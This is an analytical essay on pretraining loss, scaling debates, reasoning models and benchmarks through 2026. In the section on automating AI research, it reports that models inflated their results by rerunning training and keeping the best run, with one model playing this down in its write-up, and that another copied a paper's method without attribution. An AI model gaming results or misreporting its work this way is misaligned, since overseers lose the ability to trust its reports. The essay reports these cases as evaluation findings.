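| Level at which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 0.98–1.01 |

At a loss of 0.69, a model is as uncertain about the next token of code as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. These losses are far lower than Chinchilla's 1.94 partly because code is more predictable than ordinary prose, so they can't be compared with Chinchilla's.

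*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) points out that the loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were almost three years apart. The exception was GPT-4.5, whose loss OpenAI's later models did not match until GPT-5.5, in 2026. Its larger training run had therefore produced a better predictor, but OpenAI then went back to weaker base models that were cheaper to use. The loss fell quickly from GPT-5.3 onwards, with a large drop by GPT-6.2 and a further one for an internal model.

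*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, METR, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. METR has since given a range of four to ten times, depending on how it fits the trend, according to the Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026).

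### Which rate was unusual?

The sevenfold ratio compares a fast period with a slow one, and the slow period may be the more unusual one. The Chinchilla law allows a rough check. In the first section's example, ten times more compute cut the part of the loss above the floor E by about 30%. Frontier training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, which would cut that part by about 20% a year even if methods didn't improve.

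Nobody outside OpenAI knows the floor for this sample of code, but it can't be higher than 0.76, because a model has already reached that loss. GPT-4's loss was therefore at least 0.15 above the floor, and the usual growth in compute should have lowered it by at least 0.03 in the following year. If the floor is 0.5, the expected drop is 0.08. The fitted rate was only 0.022, and most of the decline used to fit it came from the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

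The floor strongly affects how unusual the recent rate is. If it is 0.5, a fall of 0.156 in a year requires about 25 times as much effective compute (compute multiplied by any gain in efficiency). If it is 0.2, five times as much is enough, which is close to the usual growth in compute alone. These figures are rough because they assume that exponents fitted to other text also apply to OpenAI's code.

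Even so, the later models rule out the simplest version of the claim that returns had run out. If GPT-4 had been close to the lowest achievable loss, no successor could have reached 0.76. Failed runs, late hardware or a decision to spend compute elsewhere would explain the slow period much better.

### Anthropic's curve

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who led the 2020 scaling-law work at OpenAI, responded on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Anthropic's loss also falls over time. Techkoll reports that METR's researchers thought it too had fallen faster in 2026, though the speed-up was less clear than OpenAI's. They suggested this was partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was nearly flat.

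The two companies measured loss on different text, so these curves don't show which had the better base model at any time. But the difference in shape is informative because both companies had access to much the same public internet. If a shortage of text had stopped pretraining from improving, it should have held back Anthropic as well.

The curves have dates on the horizontal axis, so they don't show how much compute each improvement took. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes OpenAI's data as confirmation that pretraining never plateaued, but would like to see the chart plotted against training FLOP. A steady fall in loss could come from increasingly large runs, from better methods and data at the same size, or from both.

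Kaplan partly answers the question for Anthropic, writing that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. The disclosure that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP supports this. The 2024 cluster in the earlier example could train such a model in about a month, so late data centres can't explain much about those models, though they may have delayed larger ones.

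But compute still matters, even if the claim is right. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research because researchers need it to discover better methods. Gundlach's group found that some of the largest efficiency gains grow with the size of the run, which makes it hard to credit progress to either algorithms or compute alone. The claim also covers all capability gains, including those from reinforcement learning. In Patel and Han's small pretraining experiments, better data accounted for more of the gain than better models did.

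### Could the break be an artefact?

OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of held-out code is small. Every model predicts the same text, so an unusually hard sample would raise all the losses but have little effect on comparisons between models. The sample could still distort the curve if it favoured some models, for example by containing many patterns that only the newer ones had been trained on.

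The tokenizer is the program that splits text into tokens. OpenAI switched to a new one with GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for the change. Suppose a file takes 1,000 tokens with the old tokenizer and a model's loss is 0.91 per token, or 910 in total. If the new tokenizer splits the same file into 950 longer tokens, an equally good model still has a total loss of 910, but its loss per token is about 0.96, which makes it look worse.

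An uncorrected tokenizer change could therefore have hidden some improvement between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, making the flat period look flatter and the later break look sharper. Tokenization could explain the fall after GPT-5.2 only if OpenAI changed tokenizers again, to one with shorter tokens.

Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve comes from testing on code. Developers have emphasized code more in recent training, so a model's predictions of code could improve steeply while its predictions of other text hardly change. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, by Vladimir Ivanov of the AI safety group Aether, provides some evidence against this. Ivanov tested open-weight models on web text, code and a mixture of other material, all from after the models' training data ended. Losses on the three collections were strongly correlated, and the choice of collection made little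 difference to the main result.

This evidence is reassuring but indirect, because OpenAI may have changed its mix of training data more than the developers of open models did. Testing OpenAI's 13 models on recent web text would settle the question. Until then, the direction of the change is more certain than its size. Anthropic's data also suggest faster improvement in 2026, and because they come from different text, errors specific to OpenAI's sample can't explain that.

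### Two years of work at once

OpenAI's break may also be real but temporary. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that several delayed improvements arrived together. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, while its researchers kept finding better methods and the company kept adding chips. Once it fixed its pretraining, it could use those methods and chips together within a few months. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as the result of two years of research.

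The timing fits this account. The kink in METR's chart is in February, close to Spud. gw puts GPT-6.2 five or six months after Spud, and outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs last three to four months. That leaves time for a few overlapping runs, each larger than the last. gw doesn't treat this account as proven but considers it the default explanation unless someone offers a better one.

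A simple average shows how much the delay could matter. The loss fell by 0.15 between GPT-4, released in March 2023, and the model with a loss of 0.76. If that model dates from around September 2026, the loss fell by about 0.04 a year on average, roughly twice METR's earlier rate and a quarter of its later one. On gw's account, this average may be a better guide to the long-run pace than either fitted line.

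The two accounts lead to different expectations for 2027. If OpenAI has been working through a backlog, the fall in loss should slow once it has applied its stored-up improvements. Pachocki instead thinks a similar avalanche of pretraining advances is conceivable as soon as 2027, overfeed.news reports. Less than a year of data since the break is too little to tell which account is right. Anthropic's faster progress in 2026 suggests that OpenAI's backlog isn't the full explanation, but the evidence for that speed-up is weaker.

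### Better scores from similar base models

OpenAI's models became much more capable while their pretraining loss stayed flat. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one score, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. GPT-4o scores 127 and o3 scores 149, although their base models have similar losses.

Most of the gap must come from what OpenAI did after pretraining. o3 had far more reinforcement learning and wrote long chains of thought before answering. The loss on a fixed text would hardly reflect the effect of the reinforcement learning, whether it created new abilities or, as Yue's group argued, brought out existing ones. Writing a chain of thought doesn't lower that loss either.

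According to Techkoll, Kaplan writes that large-scale reinforcement learning at Anthropic also greatly raised Claude's capabilities, as measured by ECI among other things, with almost no change in loss. Ivanov gives the more extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It would have an infinite loss on any text containing a Z, but could still be extremely capable.

Capability gains sped up during the years when OpenAI's loss was flat. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures: ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine-learning programs. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the data up to a given date and checked how well each predicted the following six months. Progress since 2023 had clearly accelerated on every measure except WeirdML. The best fit was a pair of straight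 lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models.

WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a set-up that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on. But it has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change in trend would be hard to detect. The measures that did show acceleration cover mostly mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. Progress may have been slower on tasks that a program can't check.

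Several things changed within a few months in 2024, including longer reasoning, more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer, so the trend alone can't show which mattered most. It also doesn't show how long the faster pace will last. *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggests that METR's time horizons may have grown faster because the compute for reinforcement learning was catching up with that for pretraining. On this view, the extra growth ends once it has caught up, and the long-term trend is brought forward by less than a year in total.

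The timing also differed between companies. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's series of short posts begun in 2024, attributes the 2024 ECI break to OpenAI, whose rate of improvement roughly doubled and whose models came to dominate the frontier. Anthropic's rate didn't change then, but it had a similar doubling in late 2025. Many people attribute the later break to AI agents helping with research, but nostalgebraist suggests it may be the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving a year later.

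Together with the loss curves, this suggests that the two companies made similar advances in a different order. OpenAI scaled up reasoning while its base models were not improving, then improved the base models. Anthropic's base models improved steadily, and its faster capability gains came later. Anyone who followed only OpenAI in 2025 could easily have concluded that pretraining had stopped producing gains and that reasoning had replaced it.

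### Why didn't scores jump in 2026?

OpenAI's loss fell suddenly in 2026, but neither ECI nor METR's own capability index shows another break at that time. If lower loss makes models more capable, the fall should have produced one.

Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich proposed an explanation in a 5 December research note, which METR describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its reports. According to Techkoll's summary, models differ in the loss of their base model and in how effectively they use many output tokens. A model can score higher on benchmarks by using tokens more effectively, while its loss barely changes. The balance between the two has varied over time among OpenAI's models, and both capability indexes let models use output tokens flexibly.

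Suppose OpenAI's ECI score rises by 16 points every year. In 2025 all 16 points might come from using tokens better, while in 2026 only eight might, with the other eight coming from a lower loss. The score would still rise in a straight line even though the loss had suddenly started to fall.

This explanation requires gains from using tokens to have slowed just as gains from pretraining sped up. That is plausible, since the reinforcement learning curves fitted by Khatri's group flatten for a fixed model, but the timing would be a convenient coincidence. A simpler possibility is that the indexes are too coarse, or include too few hard tasks, to show a change within a few months. The lower loss may also take time to improve performance if developers have to adapt their later training to a new base model.

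If METR's explanation is right, scores on tasks where models can't write out their reasoning should have changed little when reasoning models arrived and then risen sharply in 2026. GPT-6 Astra did far better than earlier models in the UK AI Security Institute's tests without written reasoning, which fits the predicted rise in 2026. But if Astra uses looping, as reported, this isn't a clean test of METR's explanation.

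### How much progress came from outside pretraining?

Ivanov made the most direct estimate, using open-weight models because anyone can measure the loss of their base models. The sample contained 19 reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, with between 8 billion and 1 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was too large for the available machine. Ivanov fitted a formula that predicts a model's ECI score from two things, the loss of its base model and its release date:

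ECI = a + b × loss + c × release date

The loss is adjusted so that the choice of tokenizer doesn't affect it. The coefficient c, the annual gain among models with equally good base models, was 6.9 points (95% confidence interval: 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models overall improved by 13.3 points a year, so progress at a fixed loss was 52% as fast as progress at the open frontier (interval: 35% to 75%). The formula explained 90% of the variation in scores.

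The release date stands in for everything except loss that changed over those 18 months, including better reinforcement learning and longer chains of thought, but also training on solutions written by stronger models. The comparison also divides a rate estimated from all 19 models by a rate for only the best ones. Using only one developer's models changed the result more than Ivanov's other checks did, though 52% stayed within the error range.

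Every model in the sample was already a reasoning model, so the estimate leaves out the jump from ordinary models to reasoning ones. At 6.9 points a year, the 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3 would have taken more than three years, but OpenAI released the two models 11 months apart. Nearly all the progress in OpenAI's released models between 2023 and late 2025 came from outside pretraining, as Don't Worry About the Vase also concludes, with GPT-4.5 again the exception. For open models since then, the share of progress from outside pretraining is closer to half.

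These shares shouldn't be read as independent contributions. In experiments by Khatri's group, reinforcement learning took a larger model further, and Raschka describes pretraining as supplying the knowledge that later training makes accessible. A better base model can therefore make the same reinforcement learning more valuable, which a formula that adds the effects of loss and date can't capture.

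Pachocki has proposed that developers agree on common limits for loss. If Ivanov's result also holds for the leading closed models, which is far from certain, freezing the loss would at most halve the speed of progress. The slowdown might be smaller, because developers would respond to a limit on pretraining by putting more money and researchers into reinforcement learning and longer thinking.

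## What did each side predict, and what happened?

In the public argument over whether scaling had stalled, several people made predictions that could be checked against later models. Those who expected further gains have mostly been right so far, but the sceptics were right that models would stay unreliable in some surprisingly simple ways.

### The end of pretraining

In the December 2024 talk, Sutskever said that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end", according to CEOInterviews' *Ilya Sutskever on AI pre-training*. He compared data to a fossil fuel whose supply had already peaked. He expected agents that can reason to come next, and expected reasoning to make them less predictable, according to Maginative's news report on the talk, *Ilya Sutskever Signals the End of Current AI Training Methods*. In a clip from April 2023, Stanford eCorner's *The Future of Deep Learning*,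 he had already said that scaling drove much of the progress from GPT-1 to GPT-3 but that things would change a little.

"As we know it" can be read in two ways. If Sutskever meant that base models would stop improving, the loss curves from 2026 contradict his prediction. If he meant that developers could no longer rely on a growing supply of new web text, the prediction has held up better, since some now generate trillions of tokens of synthetic text. The move towards agents and reasoning also happened.

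A 2025 blog post, *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, made nearly the opposite forecast. It used the benchmark scores of eight Llama 3 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, to estimate how much scores should rise with more pretraining compute. GPT-4.5, which used about ten times GPT-4's compute, matched or beat that estimate. It disappointed people because smaller models with better post-training had come out between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5.

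The post predicted that developers would return to pretraining. It argued that reinforcement learning on every kind of task is expensive and can damage other skills, and that with heavy use, a bigger model becomes cheaper than long chains of thought. Pretraining gains returned in 2026, but at Anthropic they seem to have come more from better methods than from the much larger runs the post expected.

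### A limit of language models as such

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, claimed more broadly that language models had a basic flaw that more data and compute wouldn't fix.

Marcus published an essay called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in March 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and argued in April 2024 that language models had reached diminishing returns. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* later found that the best ECI score began rising 90% faster that same month. Marcus can reply that the speed-up came with reasoning models, so ordinary language models may have levelled off. He has also long argued for combining neural networks with explicit symbolic programs, and a model that writes and runs code is arguably such a combination.

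LeCun said in a March 2025 podcast interview that developers would not reach human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs". This is hard to test, because people disagree about what "human-level" means and developers have done more than just scale. An older argument of LeCun's is easier to check. Suppose each token has a chance e of taking an answer off course, and the model can never recover. The chance that an answer of n tokens stays correct is then

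(1 − e)^n

A 10,000-token answer is right 37% of the time if the model averages one such error per 10,000 tokens, and about once in 22,000 attempts if it averages one per 1,000. Long chains of thought made o1 much better at mathematics, although these figures imply that they should be nearly useless. The arithmetic is correct, but it wrongly assumes that a model can't recover from an error. Reasoning models often notice a mistake and go back.

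### How long could reasoning training grow?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2025 that "we are still very early on the scaling curve" for reinforcement learning. He argued that spending $1 million instead of $100,000 was enough for huge gains, and that companies were racing to spend hundreds of millions and then billions. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* also predicted much better results soon, because DeepSeek had spent only about $1 million on reinforcement learning for R1.

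When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, its researcher Noam Brown said that the model thought for seconds but that the company wanted "future versions to think for hours, days, even weeks". He asked what people would pay for a new cancer drug or a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The 88-hour Navier–Stokes run reached the scale of days within two years, although it relied on thousands of agents as well as long reasoning.

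The best-known warning of a slowdown came in May 2025, in Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*. OpenAI had trained o3 with ten times as much reasoning compute as o1 and released it four months after o1. *How far can reasoning models scale* estimated that R1's reinforcement learning took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, while the largest training runs of any kind used more than 10^26, about 170 times as much. If reasoning compute kept growing tenfold every three to five months, it would close that gap in 7 to 11 months. After that, it could grow only as fast as total training compute, about fourfold a year, and progress might slow too.

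The newsletter gave other reasons for a slowdown. Developers might run out of suitably hard and varied problems, and the training might not carry over well to subjects outside mathematics and coding. But it also said that better data and algorithms might have produced most of the gains, in which case progress could stay fast after compute growth slowed. Epoch AI and Amodei therefore agreed about the near future but disagreed about how long the cheap gains would last.

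Developers don't publish their spending on reinforcement learning, so outsiders can't tell whether growth in that spending slowed when predicted. Progress in capabilities did not slow much. GPT-5 scored 20 points higher on the ECI than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 14 months earlier. After another 14 months, *The Epoch Brief* reported that Google's Gemini 4 Argon was 16 points above GPT-5 and that two other models scored higher still. But OpenAI's base models began improving again in early 2026, which could have hidden a slowdown in the gains from reinforcement learning.

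### "The Illusion of Thinking"

The best-known test of the sceptical case came in June 2025, when *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reported that reasoning models fail completely once a puzzle gets hard enough. The researchers, at Apple, used puzzles because they could control the difficulty and models were unlikely to have memorised the solutions. Marcus responded to the paper with a newsletter post titled "A knockout blow for LLMs?"

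The paper uses four puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves. The others involve swapping checkers, rearranging blocks and taking people across a river in a small boat. A simulator checked every move. The main comparisons were between Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, and between DeepSeek's R1 and V3, with 25 attempts at each puzzle size and a limit of 64,000 tokens.

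On easy puzzles, the models without long reasoning did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium ones, the reasoning models did better, even when both kinds had the same token budget. On hard ones, both kinds' accuracy fell to zero. As the puzzles neared the difficulty at which the reasoning models failed, those models also began to use fewer reasoning tokens, though they were far below the token limit. Giving them the solution algorithm for two of the puzzles didn't help.

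Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, crediting Claude Opus with most of the writing. The reply's strongest point is that some of the river puzzles had no solution. Six or more pairs of people cannot all cross under the rules in a boat that holds three, yet the simulator scored these cases as failures.

Lawsen also argued that models were running out of room for their output, or responding as if they were. At ten tokens per move, a list of moves for 12 disks takes about 41,000 tokens, and one for 13 disks takes about 82,000, which exceeds the limit. But most models had already failed by nine disks, which needs only about 5,000. Lawsen attributes these earlier failures to models cutting their answers short. In someone else's replication, one model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

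Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, and their programs were nearly always right. This test had few trials, and it shows that a model knows the method, which is easier than carrying out 32,767 moves without a mistake. The unsolvable cases also don't explain every failure, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed the river puzzle with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves. It typically went wrong after about four moves.

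A model's success rate can collapse suddenly even if its reasoning doesn't break down at some level of difficulty. The table shows how often a model would complete the Tower of Hanoi if it made each move correctly with a fixed probability and never fixed an error.

| Disks | Moves | Success at 99% per move | Success at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
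| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 0% | 2% |

If a model has a 99% chance of getting each move right, its chance of solving the whole puzzle drops from 73% with five disks to 8% with eight. Cutting the error rate to a tenth moves that drop about three disks higher. Accumulated errors would also explain why giving the models the algorithm didn't help, since a model that makes mistakes carrying out a method gains little from being given it. They don't explain why the models produced less reasoning on harder puzzles, or why Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but fewer than 50 with twelve.

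Shojaee and colleagues suspected that the river puzzle was harder for the models because large versions of it are rare on the web. The experiment is good evidence that these models relied on familiar patterns, but much weaker evidence of a permanent limit, because it covers only one generation of models, all from early 2025 or before, and what the researchers call a narrow slice of reasoning tasks.

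### Two benchmarks that were supposed to be hard

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples. Its designers meant it to be easy for people and hard for AI. François Chollet and colleagues reported in May 2025 that o3 scored 3%. In November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test. On Humanity's Last Exam, the best score in its original paper was 8%. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% in November 2026, using tools.

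Anyone who expected language models to stop improving in 2024 or 2025 would have predicted much lower scores. But the scores don't show which method caused the improvement. Between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI improved its base models, expanded reinforcement learning and changed how models use their tokens. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* attributes that model to years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. Isolating the effect of one change would require comparing the new model with a version that lacked only that change, and no developer has published such a test at this scale.

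Even a change to the test set-up can produce a large gain. MINT Lab's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on a test in the ARC series. The official software deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and eventually dropped its older actions too. When testers kept the reasoning and condensed old material instead of deleting it, the score rose to 38.3% and the model wrote a sixth as many tokens.

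The 66-point rise on Humanity's Last Exam also reflects several changes. McFadyen's group found that a much larger token budget raised a fixed model's score on that exam by about 12 points. The model with the newer score was allowed to use tools, so thinking longer probably accounts for only part of the rise.

### Coffee mugs and neon signs

More careful sceptics accept these gains but argue that they stop where answers are hard to check, because reinforcement learning then has no reliable reward. By November 2026 AI had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the problem in Brown's question. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google paper from that month, showed that frontier models could still fail to count the coffee mugs with no steam rising from them in a picture.

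The benchmark has 544 such questions, grouped into 136 families of four close variants of the same task. Models answered every question six times. Besides the usual pass@k, the researchers measured pass^k, the chance that all k attempts are correct. If a model gets five out of six attempts right, its pass@4 is 100% but its pass^4 is 33%. The strictest measure requires four correct answers to each of a family's four questions, or 16 correct answers in all.

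GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% of questions correctly on a single try and met the 16-in-a-row standard on 92.4% of families. Claude Opus 5.5 was only 6.6 points behind on single tries but 29.4 points behind on the stricter measure. Among the top 12 models, most families with any failure had errors on just one question, and the model got the other three right every time, so the models usually had the ability but didn't apply it consistently.

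The table shows the share of families that met the strict standard in two of the benchmark's four areas.

| Model | Mathematics and algorithms | Vision |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, low effort | 55.1% | 66.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 97.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 70.8% | 30.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 83.3% | 62.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.5% | 73.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.3% | 90.2% |

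More thinking raised Gemini's score by 42 points in mathematics but by only three in vision. About 73% of all wrong answers came from misperceiving an image, most often by misjudging a position or direction or by miscounting. If a model miscounts the objects in an image, reasoning about that number won't correct it, just as reasoning can't supply a fact the model never learned.

However, a count of mugs is as easy to check as an arithmetic answer, so developers can train models on such questions. The newer Claude and GPT models in the table did far better on vision than the ones just before them. The obstacle limits what extra thinking can achieve, but better training seems able to overcome it.

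The benchmark also makes models look somewhat worse than they are, because the researchers kept only questions that some earlier model had failed. On the final set, people working alone with pen and paper got 90.8% of the original questions right. Each person answered each question once, so nobody knows how people would do on the 16-in-a-row standard. People and models fail on different kinds of questions. In a larger pool of candidate questions, people did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always solved, and found counting objects among the easiest tasks.

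### Work that is hard to grade

Tasks where someone has to judge the quality of the work give better evidence on the objection. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards they apply to colleagues. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. A month later, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that the next versions of both models also fell short of the standard for an employee. By contrast, models improved quickly at the video game Slay the Spire, where every run has a clear result. *The Epoch Brief* reported that in six months they had gone from struggling with the game to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty.

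That comparison fits the objection well, though the test had only 11 tasks and a score of 65% is far from failure. Models can also struggle with tasks that have a clear result. *The Epoch Brief* also reported that in July 2026 they still struggled at a complex board game used to test whether they learn from repeated attempts.

Judgments about which research is worth doing are even harder to turn into a reward, because experts disagree. Anthropic built a test from 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, where a model has to pick the proposal in each pair that experienced researchers prefer. Human researchers agree with the test's labels only about 77% of the time, so a model trained on such judgments would learn from a signal that is wrong, or at least disputed, in nearly a quarter of cases.

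### Inventing a training method

AI research is the most closely watched example, because models that could do it would speed up work on every method in dispute. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that most tests of this ability cover narrow tasks whose results are easy to check. In its two case studies, agents did the engineering for unpublished research questions, but the original researchers rejected both resulting papers.

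*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) reported Epoch AI's attempt to have models rediscover a real invention, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Epoch AI used GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had not seen the paper describing the method. It gave each model 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access, and asked it to beat a strong existing method.

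Fable 5's method brought no real improvement. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. At equal training time, it achieved 15% of the gain. Most of the idea behind Sol's method seems to have come from earlier work.

Both models also made their results look better by repeating almost identical training runs and keeping the best. If a useless method's score varies randomly from run to run, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. The lack of a checker was only part of the problem. The models had a number to optimise, but it was noisy, and only people reading the work closely could tell whether the method was new or did anything.

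Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training did better but still didn't match its result. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly copying the paper's method without attribution. The models therefore had trouble carrying out an idea as well as coming up with one. The test covers only one invention, and Owen and Bye stress that the models did far better than models from a year earlier would have.

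### Choosing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), published in the same month, gives the strongest evidence on the other side. It tests only one part of research, which is deciding which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. The model under test describes each experiment, and a separate, fixed model writes and runs the code. The eight tasks include choosing pretraining data and training small language models. At least two human experts attempted each task under the same conditions, with 40 hours on one GPU, and the best attempt became the baseline.

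The main score, called the multiplier, is a ratio of computing time. If an expert needed 40 hours to reach a result and the model needed 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. The quality of their final results, regardless of time, has doubled every 14.6 months and shows no clear acceleration. So models have recently improved mostly by reaching good results sooner.

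Jaffe and Sherburn tested extra thinking by making Opus 5.0 keep reasoning while its experiments ran, up to at least 200,000 tokens each time. Its multiplier rose 1.38-fold at 53% higher cost, a modest gain that could be due to chance. The model also began writing down numerical predictions before each experiment and deciding in advance when to abandon it.

The researchers also checked 540 final submissions by models for originality. None contained a component that was new to the literature. The best submissions mostly combined known techniques, but so did those of the human experts, who didn't invent anything either. Forty GPU-hours may favour recombination, so this result can't show that models are unable to invent. Models were worse than the best experts at telling a real improvement from noise, and Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check. This is a milder form of the weakness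 that Owen and Bye found.

TasteVal normally gives models a quick and reliable score after each experiment. To see how much models depend on this score, Jaffe and Sherburn hid it and the scoring method in four tasks. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant, and the experts used for comparison had seen their own scores. Both models responded by building their own tests. Opus 4.5 mostly built them from examples in its training data, and these tests often predicted the real score poorly. Opus 5.0 often looked for public datasets that resembled the hidden one.
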